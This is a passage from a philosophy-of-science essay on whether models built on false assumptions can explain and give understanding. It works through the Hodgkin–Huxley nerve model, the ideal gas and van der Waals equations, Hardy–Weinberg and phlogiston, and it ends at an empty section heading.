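V is the voltage, measured from its resting value. V_K and V_Na are the voltages at which potassium and sodium have no net tendency to cross the membrane. G_K and G_Na are the largest possible *conductances*, which measure how easily each kind of ion gets through. The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1, so n⁴ is the fraction of the potassium conductance in use at a given moment. Each of the three variables obeys the same simple kind of equation. For n it is

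dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn,

where α and β depend only on the voltage.

The fourth power makes the conductance very sensitive to n. When Hodgkin and Huxley raised the voltage in one fibre by 38 millivolts, n rose from 0.315 at rest and settled at 0.806. The conductance rose from 0.24 to 10.29 millisiemens per square centimetre, a factor of (0.806/0.315)⁴, or about 43.

The fourth power also accounts for the slow start. In the same experiment n approached its new value with a time constant of 2.6 milliseconds. After one millisecond n had covered about a third of the distance and reached 0.47, but the conductance had made only a tenth of its rise. When n decreases, the fourth power speeds the fall in conductance, because if n decays as e⁻ᵗ, then n⁴ decays as e⁻⁴ᵗ. The measured conductance did rise slowly at first and fall without delay.

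The equation for sodium has the extra variable h because sodium conductance shuts off while the voltage is still high. A rise in voltage increases m quickly and reduces h more slowly, so the product m³h rises and then falls.

Hodgkin and Huxley took all their constants from clamp experiments. Without adjusting anything to improve the result, they then added the currents together, including a small leak and the current that charges the membrane, and calculated what an unclamped fibre would do. The calculated impulse had roughly the right shape, size and speed, and a second impulse was hard to trigger straight after the first, as in a real nerve.

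### Gating particles and real channels

To account for the fourth power, Hodgkin and Huxley suggested that potassium can cross the membrane only where four similar particles have all moved to a certain region, such as the inner face. If each particle is there with probability n, independently of the others, all four are there with probability n⁴. The path opens only when the last particle arrives and closes as soon as one leaves, which makes the timing of the current easy to follow. For sodium, they imagined three particles that open the path and a fourth that blocks it.

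Hodgkin and Huxley warned that their physical interpretation of the equations was "unlikely to provide a correct picture of the membrane". They wrote that very different equations would probably have fitted the measurements equally well, so the success of their own was no evidence for the particles. They chose the fourth power partly for convenience. A fifth or sixth power might have matched the slow start better, but they thought the improvement was not worth the extra complication.

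Biologists have since found that sodium and potassium cross through separate channels made of protein. Catacuzzeno and Franciolini (2022), in *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels*, review this work, and their findings can stand beside the picture of 1952:

| Hodgkin and Huxley's suggestion | Later findings |
|---|---|
| Four particles control each potassium path | A potassium channel has four subunits, each with its own voltage sensor |
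| Three particles open each sodium path and one blocks it | A sodium channel has four linked sections; three seem to do most of the opening, and the fourth affects the shutting-off |
| Negatively charged particles move inwards | Positively charged parts of the channel move outwards |
| Each particle has two positions | The sensors pass through at least three states |
| The particles always move independently | The sensors move mostly independently until the last step, when they act together |
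| At least 6 charges move to open a sodium path and 4.5 to open a potassium path | About 12 to 16 charges move in either kind of channel |

Catacuzzeno and Franciolini call the exponents in Hodgkin and Huxley's equations a "remarkable prediction", while Craver calls the partial match between the equations and the channels "merely fortuitous". Craver seems to be right about the number four, given what Hodgkin and Huxley wrote about higher powers. If they had cared more about the fit to their data, they might have chosen five or six and been wrong about the number of parts.

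Hodgkin and Huxley deserve more credit for proposing the moving charges, because they had an argument for them. The sodium conductance grew by a factor of e, about 2.7, for every 4 millivolts. A single elementary charge crossing the membrane would give that factor only for every 25 millivolts or so, which suggests that about six charges cross. Their movement should produce a small current. Hodgkin and Huxley saw no sign of this current and concluded that it must be very small, and other researchers recorded it about twenty years later. But electrical measurements could not settle what was moving, because negative charge moving inwards has the same electrical effect as positive charge moving outwards.

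### Did the model explain the impulse?

Craver says the equations do not explain the action potential. In his view, n, m and h are like Ptolemy's circles, because they reproduce the changes in conductance without showing how the membrane causes them. He treats the particles as at most a how-possibly sketch. He thinks the explanation came later, when Bertil Hille, Clay Armstrong and others showed that channels exist and how they open and close. He concedes that, apart from the equations, Hodgkin and Huxley knew a good deal about the mechanism, including that ions cross the membrane and change its voltage, and he calls this knowledge a partial explanation.

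The philosopher Marcel Weber had used the model to defend a version of Hempel's view that laws do the explaining. The equations do rely on laws of physics, such as Ohm's law. Craver argues against Weber in *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model* and sides with what he takes to be Hodgkin and Huxley's own verdict. His general reason is that reliable regularities can hold between things that don't explain each other. If a barometer were falling, a storm would be on its way, but the barometer doesn't explain the storm.

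Hodgkin and Huxley's own assessment supports Craver less than he suggests. In 2006 he quotes their warning that the equations are only an empirical description of the changes in the membrane's permeability to ions. His quotation ends just before they say they consider it established that permeability changes of this kind are "a sufficient explanation" of the wide range of phenomena they had reproduced. So they claimed that the permeability changes explain the impulse, but denied having explained the permeability changes themselves.

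In *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, Levy builds a defence of the model around this passage, which he credits Weber with first pointing to in the debate. Craver calls the model a sketch, with gaps still to fill. Levy replies that it is an abstraction, and that the structure of the channels is irrelevant. He thinks the model shows how a smooth impulse results from many separate gates, each of which opens and closes at random, with a probability that depends on the voltage. To see this, a reader needs to know that the gates are separate, but not what they are made of.

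Levy finds some evidence for separate gates in the 1952 paper. For instance, warming the fibre made the sodium conductance rise much faster but hardly changed its maximum, as one would expect if heat speeds up the gates without adding new ones. Levy goes too far when he says that Hodgkin and Huxley ruled out the rival idea that carrier molecules move the ions across. They excluded only the particular carrier mechanism they had started with and said that some other carrier remained possible. The best evidence came in 1980, when Frederick Sigworth and Erwin Neher published recordings from single sodium channels, which switched on and off in random steps. Without needing to know the shape of a channel, they could test whether many such channels would produce the current seen in a whole cell, and the sum of several hundred recordings did look like that smooth current.

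Levy is right about the impulse. Voltage, currents and conductances all have counterparts in the fibre, and the model shows how they affect one another. On his reading, n⁴ also has a counterpart, the proportion of potassium channels that are open, although n alone only roughly matches a real sensor. The model can therefore come close to meeting Kaplan and Craver's requirement at the level of the whole membrane. The later discovery that sensors act together in the last step doesn't undermine this conclusion, because it concerns the parts of a single channel, and Levy's reading requires only that the channels be independent of each other.

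Craver is right about the conductances. Hodgkin recalled that he and Huxley had hoped to learn about the molecules and then settled for the "more pedestrian aim" of finding simple equations, so they left unexplained something they had wanted to explain. Levy accepts that the model doesn't explain how the gates work. He defends it for leaving out their structure and doesn't argue that particles crossing the membrane explain anything, so the dispute doesn't support the idea that a wrong mechanism can explain. But the particles made the fourth power intelligible, and they still do for students who know that the real sensors work differently.

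### Is an explanation a mechanism or a description of one?

When a doctor tells a family that a blood clot caused a death, "the explanation" could mean the clot or what the doctor said. The philosopher Wesley Salmon preferred the first sense. On this view, which philosophers call *ontic*, explanations are facts in the world, such as the mechanism that produced the phenomenon. Craver uses both senses in his 2006 paper, writing that models explain and also of "the mechanism that explains" a phenomenon's features. If the explanation is the mechanism itself, nobody can have a false one, and Gamow had no explanation of protein synthesis at all.

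Bechtel and Abrahamsen belong to the same mechanist tradition as Salmon but disagree with him on this point in *Explanation* (2005). They hold that explaining is something people do, using representations such as diagrams, equations and physical models. They note that mechanisms were at work long before scientists discovered them and used them in explanations. They also note that scientists sometimes give incorrect mechanistic explanations, which represent mechanisms that don't operate in nature.

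Neither argument is decisive. A follower of Salmon can reply that the explanation existed before anyone knew it, and that an incorrect explanation is a failed attempt at one. But the choice between the views does affect what counts as a good explanation. Bechtel and Abrahamsen think a diagram can help a scientist keep track of many interacting parts in a way that a list of sentences cannot. They cite the biochemist Christian de Duve, who remembered another scientist's diagrams of cell particles when an experiment on a liver enzyme went wrong. The diagrams led him to think that the enzyme was attached to some structure inside the cell, and he went on to discover the lysosome. On the ontic view, such a diagram only helps people find or communicate an explanation, but Bechtel and Abrahamsen think it can be part of the explanation, so how good the explanation is depends partly on human memory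 and eyesight.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen still want models to be correct, meaning that they accurately describe the relevant aspects of the real mechanism. But their view, like that of the 2000 paper, allows them to say that Gamow explained protein synthesis and that his explanation was wrong.

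## The view that understanding requires truth

Craver requires an explanation to match the real mechanism, and factivists similarly hold that understanding requires truth. Everyday speech supports them, since nobody would say that a house burned down because of faulty wiring and also that the wiring was fine. Doyle, Egan and colleagues give this example in *Non-Factive Understanding* but resist the factivist conclusion, because scientists, unlike most people, regularly explain things with assumptions they know to be false. Still, most people would say that a biologist who believed in Gamow's holes misunderstood protein synthesis.

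The philosopher Michael Strevens has put the view most strictly. *Understanding Realism* (Rice 2021) quotes his definition, by which someone understands a phenomenon "just in case they grasp a correct scientific explanation" of it. By this definition, the woman who has only heard that the Moon causes the tides doesn't understand them, because she has a correct explanation but doesn't grasp it. The believer in holes doesn't understand either, because the explanation that person grasps is incorrect.

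Physicists' favourite explanations contain known falsehoods, which is a problem for factivists. They have several ways of dealing with it, which they have debated mostly using the example of the ideal gas law.

### One mole of carbon dioxide

The law is

PV = nRT,

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, T its absolute temperature, n the amount of gas in moles and R a constant. The law itself doesn't mention molecules. Physicists derive it from a model in which the molecules are points that exert no forces on each other, and both assumptions are false. Doyle and colleagues complain, rightly, that philosophers often treat the law and the model as one thing. The law is what the model explains.

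The derivation is short because it assumes that the molecules exert no forces on each other. Doubling the volume then doubles the number of places open to each molecule, so the number of arrangements of N molecules is proportional to Vᴺ. In statistical mechanics, the pressure is kT times the rate at which the logarithm of this number grows with volume, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The logarithm of Vᴺ is N ln V, which grows at the rate N/V. So P = NkT/V, and since Nk equals nR, this is the ideal gas law. If there were forces between the molecules, the position of each would depend on all the others, and a very complicated sum would replace Vᴺ.

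The van der Waals equation corrects both assumptions:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant b allows for the room that the molecules take up, and a for their attraction to each other, which lowers the pressure. For carbon dioxide a is about 3.64 bar·litre²/mol² and b about 0.0427 litre/mol. For one mole at 300 K, nRT is 24.94 litre-bar. In a 25-litre container the van der Waals pressure is therefore

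24.94/(25 − 0.0427) − 3.64/25² ≈ 0.994 bar,

and in half a litre it is

24.94/(0.5 − 0.0427) − 3.64/0.5² ≈ 40.0 bar.

| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation | Real carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.998 bar | 0.994 bar | about 0.993 bar |
| Half a litre | 49.9 bar | 40.0 bar | about 39 bar |

The ideal gas law also implies that halving the volume doubles the pressure. This is true of the large container to within one percent, but in the small one, halving the volume raises the pressure by only about 55%. Below about 0.16 litres the gas starts to turn into liquid, which the ideal gas law doesn't cover. The van der Waals equation is also wrong here, because between roughly 0.15 and 0.11 litres it implies that squeezing the gas *lowers* the pressure. *Truth, Understanding, and Normativity in Scientific Models* (Spagnesi 2025) describes how physicists repair this with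 a further rule, due to Maxwell, that replaces the impossible stretch with a constant pressure.

### Saying that something makes no difference

Strevens thinks that a physicist who sets the forces to zero is telling her readers something true, that the forces make no difference to what she wants to explain, rather than describing the gas. She proves it by deriving the law without the forces. For Strevens, the explanation is the part of the model that matches reality, and that part must account for the phenomenon on its own. In the gas case, it includes the large number of molecules and the way the space available to each one grows with the volume.

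This only works where the forces are unimportant. Rice's *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* (2018) quotes a test from Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober, who call an idealization harmless if correcting it would make little difference to the predicted value. Correcting both assumptions changes the predicted pressure of carbon dioxide by 0.4% in the 25-litre container and by 20% in the half-litre one. So a physicist who ignores the forces tells the truth about the gas in the larger container but misleads people about it in the smaller one.

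Even in the large container, "no difference" has to mean "no difference that matters here". A chemist can accept the claim if she needs the pressure to within one percent, but not to within a tenth of a percent. This isn't a serious problem for Strevens, provided that he is explaining the *approximate* inverse relation between pressure and volume, since no real gas obeys the exact one.

Liquid helium, which Doyle and colleagues use against factivists, is a harder case. If physicists treat it as a gas of atoms that don't interact, quantum mechanics predicts a phase transition at about 3.3 K. Real helium does become a superfluid, a liquid that flows without friction, but at 2.17 K. The prediction is about 50% too high, and atoms in a liquid interact strongly, so the forces between them must make a difference. Strevens can at most say that they make no difference to whether a transition occurs,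 and physicists would need a better theory to establish that.

### Central beliefs and near misses

Jonathan Kvanvig allows understanding to include some false beliefs if they are peripheral to the subject. This is surely right about people. Rice gives the example of someone who knows a great deal about the Roman Empire but thinks Rome lies on Italy's northern border. We would correct her mistake without denying that she understands the empire.

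Kvanvig's rule doesn't help much with the gas, because the assumption about forces is central to the derivation. A physicist can't get to Vᴺ without it. Rice adds that scientists rarely believe their idealizations, so these are not false beliefs, either central or peripheral. Kvanvig's rule was made for mistaken beliefs, so it doesn't cover them.

Moti Mizrahi defends the ideal gas law rather than the model used to derive it. He holds that deriving a law from false assumptions doesn't make the law false, and that PV = nRT is part of the truth about gases. Understanding then improves, he says, when the van der Waals equation explains why real gases deviate from the law. Doyle and colleagues reply that this misses the question, which is whether false claims about molecules help us understand the law. They add that the van der Waals equation is a different object of understanding, so moving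 to it can't show that anyone understands the ideal gas law better.

The first reply is fair. The second depends on what someone wants to understand. If they want to understand the pressure of carbon dioxide in a half-litre bottle, both equations are about that pressure, and the van der Waals equation gives a better understanding of it.

Other factivists say that approximate truth is enough. John Greco compares idealizations with saying that it is three o'clock when it is 3:01. Doyle and colleagues object that "the molecules do not interact" isn't a near miss, because far more than a few of the molecules in a gas interact. But we can restate the claim as one about the effect of the interactions, namely that the pressure is within half a percent of what it would be without them. That is true of the 25-litre container but not of the half-litre one.

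Niiniluoto, in *Explanation by Idealized Theories*, treats idealized laws as conditionals and requires explanatory theories to be close to the truth, but not strictly true. The ideal gas law, for example, becomes the claim that PV = nRT would hold if molecules were points without forces between them. This conditional is true whatever container the carbon dioxide is in, so it isn't enough for deciding whether to trust the law in half a litre. We also need to know how far the real gas is from the ideal one.

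### Convenience

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, also accept approximate truth as the standard. They argue that a model's false parts are convenient because they make calculations easier and important features easier to notice, but that everything of value for understanding comes from the true parts.

They support this by deriving the ideal gas law from the more accurate *virial expansion*:

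PV/nRT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

B depends on the forces between pairs of molecules, C on those within groups of three, and so on. For one mole of carbon dioxide, with B calculated from the van der Waals constants, B/V is −0.004 in 25 litres and −0.21 in half a litre. Someone with this equation can see that the forces hardly matter in the large container and why they matter in the small one. The simple model gave the right answer about the large container only because these terms are small there.

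Sullivan and Khalifa argue against the view that making a truth easier to notice is itself a contribution to knowledge. They imagine people who can grasp that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to gases only by pretending that the molecules are a community that has banished Einstein. The pretence leads these people to a truth, but hardly anyone would call it good reasoning about gases.

Kareem Khalifa has argued on both sides. In *Non-Factive Understanding*, he and his colleagues compared the two derivations and judged them roughly equal, because the simple derivation shows more clearly *that* the forces are irrelevant and the virial derivation shows more clearly *why*. In his paper with Emily Sullivan, he says he no longer thinks easy calculation has value as a means to knowledge.

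Doyle and colleagues also claimed that the virial derivation needs an idealization of its own, in which the volume and the number of molecules go to infinity while the density stays fixed. They seem to be mistaken about where the idealization comes in. The corrections shrink when the density falls, not when the container grows at a fixed density. Physicists do use an infinite limit to derive the expansion, but for 6 × 10²³ molecules the resulting error is far too small to measure. A factivist can simply say that the corrections come to 0.4%.

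So Sullivan and Khalifa are right about what justifies the simple model. But they concede more than they seem to about people who can't follow the better one. They distinguish understanding a phenomenon from understanding what a model says, which they call the model's *legibility*, and they point out that many crackpot models are legible. But they allow that a model may have to be legible to scientists to give them understanding. If so, a student who can follow the simple derivation but gets lost in the virial expansion needs the falsehood to understand anything about gases, even though "mere convenience" accurately describes its role in the physics.

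### The model as a tool

Other factivists accept that falsehoods may be indispensable for reaching understanding but deny that they are part of it. Lawler (2019), in *Scientific understanding and felicitous legitimate falsehoods*, calls this the extraction view. For example, a physicist uses the ideal gas model to work out that halving the volume of 25 litres of carbon dioxide will roughly double its pressure. On this view, she understands that true claim, and the model's false assumption that molecules are point-like was only a tool for reaching it. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* interprets even Catherine Elgin, whom most people consider a leading non-factivist, as giving falsehoods only this instrumental role.

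The members of this group disagree about what one has to extract. Lawler leaves the kind of truth open. Rice wants truths about what would happen if features of the system were different, and he wants them to fit into a larger body of mostly true beliefs. Pincock (2020), in *A Defense of Truth as a Necessary Condition on Scientific Explanation*, is stricter. He thinks each idealization must have a true part and that a wholly true derivation must run through these parts. For instance, "the molecules exert no forces" implies "the forces do not change the pressure much", which is true in the large container. On his view, a scientist who uses an idealization is committed to the claim that such a derivation exists, even if nobody can give it yet.

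Rice doubts that we can usually divide models in this way. He argues in *Models Don't Decompose That Way* that a model's assumptions work together and distort nearly everything about its target. One of his examples is the Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics. Suppose that 70% of the copies of a gene in a population are of type A and 30% are of type a. If the organisms mate at random, 49% of their offspring will have two copies of A, 42% one of each and 9% two of a. The share of A is still 70% (49% plus half of 42%), so the proportions never change.

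The Hardy–Weinberg model assumes an infinite population without selection, mutation or migration, all of which affect real evolution. Biologists nevertheless learned something true from it, which is that Mendelian inheritance preserves variation. Darwin's followers had worried that inheritance would blend differences away and leave no variation for natural selection to act on. Strevens could accept this example too, because selection and migration are irrelevant if the question is what inheritance alone does to variation. Rice has a stronger case with helium, where physicists learned from a model that a transition could occur, although the forces it ignores do matter.

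### The lucky astrologers

Spagnesi argues that it matters where the extracted truths come from, so they can't be all that counts. He imagines a community that explains human behaviour with an astrological model and, by luck, gets true explanations that connect real causes with real effects. Spagnesi thinks its members still don't understand human behaviour. They are like someone who asks a partygoer dressed as a fireman why a house burned down, and the partygoer happens to guess correctly that it was the wiring. This differs from the earlier case of the burned house, where the man was lucky to find a good source, because the partygoer isn't a source at all.

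Rice can answer that the astrologers' beliefs aren't justified, since he requires beliefs to be justified as well as true. But Spagnesi asks what could justify a belief that someone derived from a model she knows to be false. Rice appeals to *universality classes*, which are groups of systems that behave alike on a large scale despite differing in detail. Spagnesi, following an objection of Pincock's, replies that we can find out whether the model and the gas belong to the same class only by checking whether the model gives right answers. He thinks Strevens and Pincock fare no better, because they justify the truths they derive by appealing to further derived truths, which also need justifying.

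He proposes that a genuine model serves as a standard with which scientists systematically compare phenomena. For gases they use the ratio PV/nRT, which is exactly 1 for an ideal gas. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 K, it is about 0.995 in 25 litres and 0.78 in half a litre. The shortfall points to attraction between the molecules. At very high pressures the ratio rises above 1 because the molecules take up room. So we can learn as much from a gas that is far from ideal as from one that is close, and we learn it through comparison, not by luck.

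This is a good description of how chemists use the ideal gas law, but comparing a gas with the model can't by itself show why the gas deviates. A ratio of 0.78 would also fit a gas whose molecules had joined up in pairs, which would leave fewer separate particles to hit the walls. To decide between pairing and attraction, scientists need independent evidence about the molecules, which they can get, for example, by firing one beam of molecules at another and measuring how they scatter. Such evidence doesn't come from the ideal gas model, so the regress that Spagnesi fears seems avoidable. The standard also doesn't settle how close is close enough. Spagnesi calls the deviations of hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen at 0 °C "relatively small" up to 400 bar, but at that pressure nitrogen deviates by about a quarter, at least as much as carbon dioxide does in half a litre.

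### Newton's motionless gas

The false assumptions so far have been idealizations. What should factivists say about a wrong mechanism that leads to the same law? In the *Principia* (1687), Isaac Newton imagined a gas of particles that stay in place and push their nearest neighbours away with a force inversely proportional to the distance between them. Compressing this gas to an eighth of its volume halves every distance, so each push doubles and four times as many particles press on each square centimetre of wall. The pressure is therefore eight times as high, as PV = nRT requires at constant temperature.

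Newton left open whether real gases consist of such particles, and we now know they don't. Gas molecules fly about and cause pressure by hitting the walls of their container, and they weakly attract each other at the distances usual in a gas.

Most of the factivist accounts easily rule out Newton's gas as a source of understanding. Strevens can't interpret the pushes as a way of saying that something makes no difference, because without them this gas has no pressure. The pushes would be central by Kvanvig's test for someone who believed in them, and they are far from true. Pincock would find no true derivation that uses them. Sullivan and Khalifa could call the model legible. It is also intelligible in the full sense, because a reader can see how the pushes would produce the law, but Sullivan and Khalifa would still deny that it gives understanding of gases. They say much the same about Thomas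 Schelling's model of segregation, in which people move house if too few of their neighbours are like them. They argue that if all real segregation came from racist institutions or racial prejudice, the model would give us no reason to think we had found an actual cause.

The extraction view is less clear. A physicist can extract from Newton's gas the truth that halving the volume of a dilute gas doubles its pressure, the same truth she would get from the ideal gas model. Lawler's version, which leaves the kind of truth open, gives no obvious reason to prefer one model to the other. Rice's version gives a reason once we ask more questions. If the gas were released into an empty vessel, particles that repel each other would speed up as they moved apart, and the gas would warm up. When James Joule tried this with air in the 1840s, he detected no change in temperature. The ideal gas model gives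 that result, since molecules that exert no forces on each other have no stored energy to release. Careful measurements show that air cools very slightly, because its molecules attract each other.

Rice thinks understanding comes in degrees, so he can say that a person who takes only the relation between pressure and volume from Newton's model of a gas understands a little about gases. Someone who believes that gas particles push each other apart, as they do in the model, is mostly wrong about what would happen in other conditions and doesn't understand why gases have pressure.

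The same goes for Gamow's holes. A biologist in 1954 could have drawn both true and false claims from them about what happens when a gene changes, and she could not have told from the scheme which were true. A physicist who uses the ideal gas law is better off, because she knows about the forces it leaves out and can work out in advance that they will matter in a half-litre bottle.

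## The view that falsehoods can be part of understanding

The ideal gas model assumes that molecules don't attract each other. A physicist who uses it knows that real molecules do, and factivists think her understanding consists of true beliefs like this one. Non-factivists think the false assumption is itself part of her understanding of the gas, because it lets her see something she would miss in a more accurate description.

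### Elgin's felicitous falsehoods

Catherine Elgin calls a falsehood *felicitous* if its inaccuracy helps people learn something about the target. *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (Elgin 2022) compares models with paint samples. A sample card has a size and a shape, but people use it to see a colour. Elgin says that the card *exemplifies* the colour, meaning that it has the colour and draws attention to it. A model exemplifies a feature that it shares with its target. For example, textbook diagrams of the Earth's orbit usually show a visibly stretched ellipse, although the long axis of the real orbit is only about 0.014% longer than the short one. A reader who knows how to use the diagram learns that the orbit is an ellipse but doesn't take measurements from the drawing.

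Elgin also thinks that some patterns show up only under false assumptions. Just before a drop falls from a tap, a thin neck of water joins it to the water above. Physicists can treat the neck as a line without width and ignore gravity. The simplified equations then show why very different liquids have the same shape at the breaking point. According to Elgin, even someone who could solve the full equations for water would not learn from them that gravity is irrelevant here or that other liquids behave the same way.

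But that person could solve the equations again for oil and for a different tap, and compare the results. So the example shows that the idealization is a much quicker way to find the pattern, and perhaps the only practical one, but it doesn't show that the pattern can't be found without it.

Elgin's second argument is that extra detail can mislead. She borrows a rule of conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice, which is that speakers shouldn't give more information than their listeners need, because people assume that whatever is mentioned matters. A teacher who writes out the whole virial expansion for a thin gas invites students to think that the later terms are important. This is a good reason to leave the terms out, but less clearly a reason to say something false, since the teacher can also leave them out by saying that they are small.

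### The Hardy–Weinberg rule in an infinite population

The Hardy–Weinberg model, in which the shares of two versions of a gene stay the same from one generation to the next, gives non-factivists a better example. Suppose that version A makes up a share p of all the copies in a population, and version a makes up the rest, q = 1 − p. If organisms mate at random, an offspring gets A from both parents with probability p × p and a from both with probability q × q. It can get one of each in two ways, each with probability pq. The proportions among the offspring are therefore

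AA: p²  Aa: 2pq  aa: q²

If a makes up 10% of the copies, then p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, so 81% of the offspring are AA, 18% are Aa and 1% are aa.

This calculation makes it easy to understand why some harmful genes can persist for a very long time. Suppose the gene a causes a disease, but only in organisms with two copies of it. Nine tenths of the copies are then in healthy carriers, so even if no sick organism reproduced, the share of a would fall only from 10% to about 9.1% in one generation.

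The model assumes an infinite population to remove the effects of chance. In a real population, each generation's genes are a random sample of the previous generation's, and the resulting random changes are called *genetic drift*. With N organisms, the typical change in the share of a is √(pq/2N) per generation. That is 3 percentage points for a population of 50 and 0.3 for a population of 5,000, and it approaches zero as N grows. As Elgin puts it, the infinite population showcases the aspects of inheritance that chance doesn't affect.

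No real population is close to infinite, but assuming an infinite one can still have little effect. In a population of 50, drift removes on average 1% of the variation (measured by 2pq) per generation, and half of it in about 70 generations. In a population of 5,000, losing half takes about 7,000 generations. So a factivist can restate the result as a truth about large populations over limited periods, much as she restated the ideal gas law as a truth about thin gases. The restatement is clumsier than the original, and few biologists would want to teach it first.

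### Potochnik's causal patterns

Angela Potochnik explains the value of such models through *causal patterns*, which are regularities in how changing one thing changes another. These patterns may have exceptions and hold only in some conditions. In *Idealization and Many Aims*, she says that someone understands a phenomenon if they grasp a causal pattern, the phenomenon fits that pattern, and the pattern concerns what they want to know.

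Whether a false assumption is acceptable then depends on the question. A biologist who wants to know what natural selection did to a trait can assume an infinite population, but one studying drift can't. Potochnik goes further than Strevens or Elgin by allowing the assumption even if drift made some difference to the outcome, as long as it didn't swamp the effect of selection.

Potochnik's condition that the phenomenon must fit the pattern is stricter than it looks, as one of her own examples shows. She says that a can of hairspray left in a car on a hot day fits the pattern in the ideal gas law, that heating a gas in a closed container raises its pressure. The law gives a rise of about 14% between 20 and 60 °C. But most hairspray cans contain a liquid propellant, and more of it evaporates as it warms. If the propellant is butane, the pressure roughly triples. The ideal gas explanation is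 easy to follow and gets the direction of the change right, but it leaves out the main cause, which is evaporation.

In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik argues that philosophers have put the burden of proof in the wrong place. She claims that factivism leaves several features of science unexplained, though she doesn't claim to refute it. The first is that scientists keep idealizations they could remove. For example, biologists explain cooperation with game theory, assuming that strategies spread in proportion to their success, even though they have more accurate models of inheritance. Adding the genetics would hide what cooperating bacteria have in common with cooperating governments.

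She also points out that scientists often have several accounts of one phenomenon that don't compete. One biologist may explain a case of cooperation by its benefits, and another by the genetic changes that led to it. Which accounts scientists develop depends partly on their interests. For example, western bluebirds in North America drive mountain bluebirds out of burned areas. One researcher may ask how access to resources leads western bluebirds to drive out the others, and another why only some western bluebirds move in.

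Factivists can accept most of this. They require an explanation to be true, not to contain as much truth as possible, and two true accounts can answer different questions about the same birds. Elgin's example of the atomic nucleus is harder for them. Physicists explain how a nucleus splits by treating it as a drop of liquid, whose particles interact strongly with their neighbours. To explain why nuclei with certain numbers of particles are unusually stable, they treat each particle as moving almost independently in shells. Read literally, the two descriptions contradict each other. A factivist has to use physics to work out which part of each is true.

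### Intelligibility for de Regt and Dieks

Lord Kelvin said the test of whether we understand a subject in physics is whether we can make a mechanical model of it. Quantum theory later described atoms as behaving unlike any machine, and physicists had to learn to understand them by other means. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks conclude that what makes a theory intelligible depends on the scientists and their context. Their test for intelligibility is whether scientists can recognize a theory's consequences without exact calculation. According to a review of de Regt's book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, this is only a sufficient condition, so a theory could be intelligible in other ways.

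Like Machamer, Darden and Craver, de Regt and Dieks let intelligibility vary between fields and periods and don't make it depend on truth. But de Regt and Dieks test what a scientist can do with a theory, while Machamer and colleagues look for an accepted activity at every step. Christiaan Huygens could follow the consequences of Newton's theory of gravity as well as anyone, so for him it passed de Regt and Dieks's test. It failed Machamer and colleagues' test because he found attraction across empty space absurd, with nothing to carry it from one body to the other.

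Astrology is also intelligible to an experienced astrologer by de Regt and Dieks's criterion, because she can tell without calculating that a person born with Mars in a prominent position should be quarrelsome. Yet "influence", the activity that is supposed to connect the planet with the person, is a filler term.

To exclude such cases, de Regt and Dieks add that a theory gives understanding of a phenomenon only if it also meets the usual logical, methodological and empirical requirements of science. Potochnik summarizes de Regt's later version as requiring empirical adequacy and internal consistency. Astrology fails the empirical requirement. In 1985 the physicist Shawn Carlson published a test in which astrologers had to pick, from three personality profiles, the one that matched a person's birth chart. They had expected to choose correctly at least half the time, but they did so only about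 a third of the time, no better than guessing.

These requirements exclude theories that disagree with what people can observe, but a theory can agree with the observations and still have the wrong mechanism. Newton's model of a gas as motionless particles gave the right relation between pressure and volume, and in 1687 nobody had the evidence to rule it out.

### False theories that improved understanding

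Felicitous falsehoods are usually assumptions that scientists know to be false, but Elgin also argues from falsehoods that people believe. *The Truth About Better Understanding?* (Ross 2021) reports this argument and tries to answer it. Copernicus gave the Earth a circular orbit round the Sun, Kepler replaced the circle with an ellipse, and Newton showed that the planets disturb each other's ellipses. Elgin says that each step improved our understanding of the cosmos, although the theories were false. Her other example is a child who learns that humans descended from apes. Elgin says that the common ancestor of humans and the other great apes wasn't strictly an ape (many biologists would say it was), but that the child still understands evolution better than one who thinks humans descended from butterflies.

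Ross replies that the child has also picked up true beliefs, such as that humans have non-human ancestors and came about through gradual change. He argues that if two children both think humans descended from apes, but one thinks it happened overnight, the other understands evolution better. And if two children share all the relevant true beliefs, and one then adds the false belief that humans descended from apes without learning anything else, her understanding doesn't improve. Ross concludes that the child's understanding comes entirely from her true beliefs, even if she would never have reached them without the false one.

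The second comparison is less convincing than the first. A false belief might help a child work out things she hasn't yet thought about. Ross says this gives her only the *capacity* to understand more, and that she understands more once she has drawn the true conclusion. But in the first comparison he treats being better at drawing conclusions as a sign of better understanding. If understanding is partly an ability, as many philosophers think, a falsehood that improves the ability can't be dismissed so quickly. A factivist would do better to point out that the same falsehood also leads to mistakes. A child who takes "apes" to mean chimpanzees will expect to find chimpanzees among her ancestors.

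Ross applies his reply to a mechanism that isn't even approximately correct, in which the Sun goes round a motionless Earth. He supposes that people who adopted this model understood the sky better than people who had only myths. He credits them with learning that many celestial bodies have regular orbits and that no divine will moves them. The second claim is historically doubtful, since many of these astronomers thought that intelligences turned the heavenly spheres. Ross could have mentioned instead that they were right that the Moon goes round the Earth and darkens when it passes through the Earth's shadow.

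De Regt and Victor Gijsbers discuss a similar case, the eighteenth-century phlogiston theory. Chemists thought that metals gave off a substance called phlogiston when they burned or rusted, and that charcoal was rich in phlogiston and could put it back. The theory let them see that burning and rusting are the same kind of change, that smelting reverses it, and that heating a metal's ash with charcoal should restore the metal, which it does. De Regt and Gijsbers think that a theory that works this well gives genuine understanding, even though phlogiston doesn't exist.

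This is the best case for saying that a wrong mechanism can give understanding, and factivists can accept that the chemists understood something. The chemists were right about which changes are alike and which reverse each other, but wrong about what moves, since metals take up oxygen when they burn. That error matters for other questions, such as whether a metal gains or loses weight when it burns (100 grams of iron turns into about 143 grams of iron oxide). Ross mentions a less generous reply, that the chemists learned how to carry out certain experiments or had only a forerunner of understanding.

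### The view that truth is irrelevant

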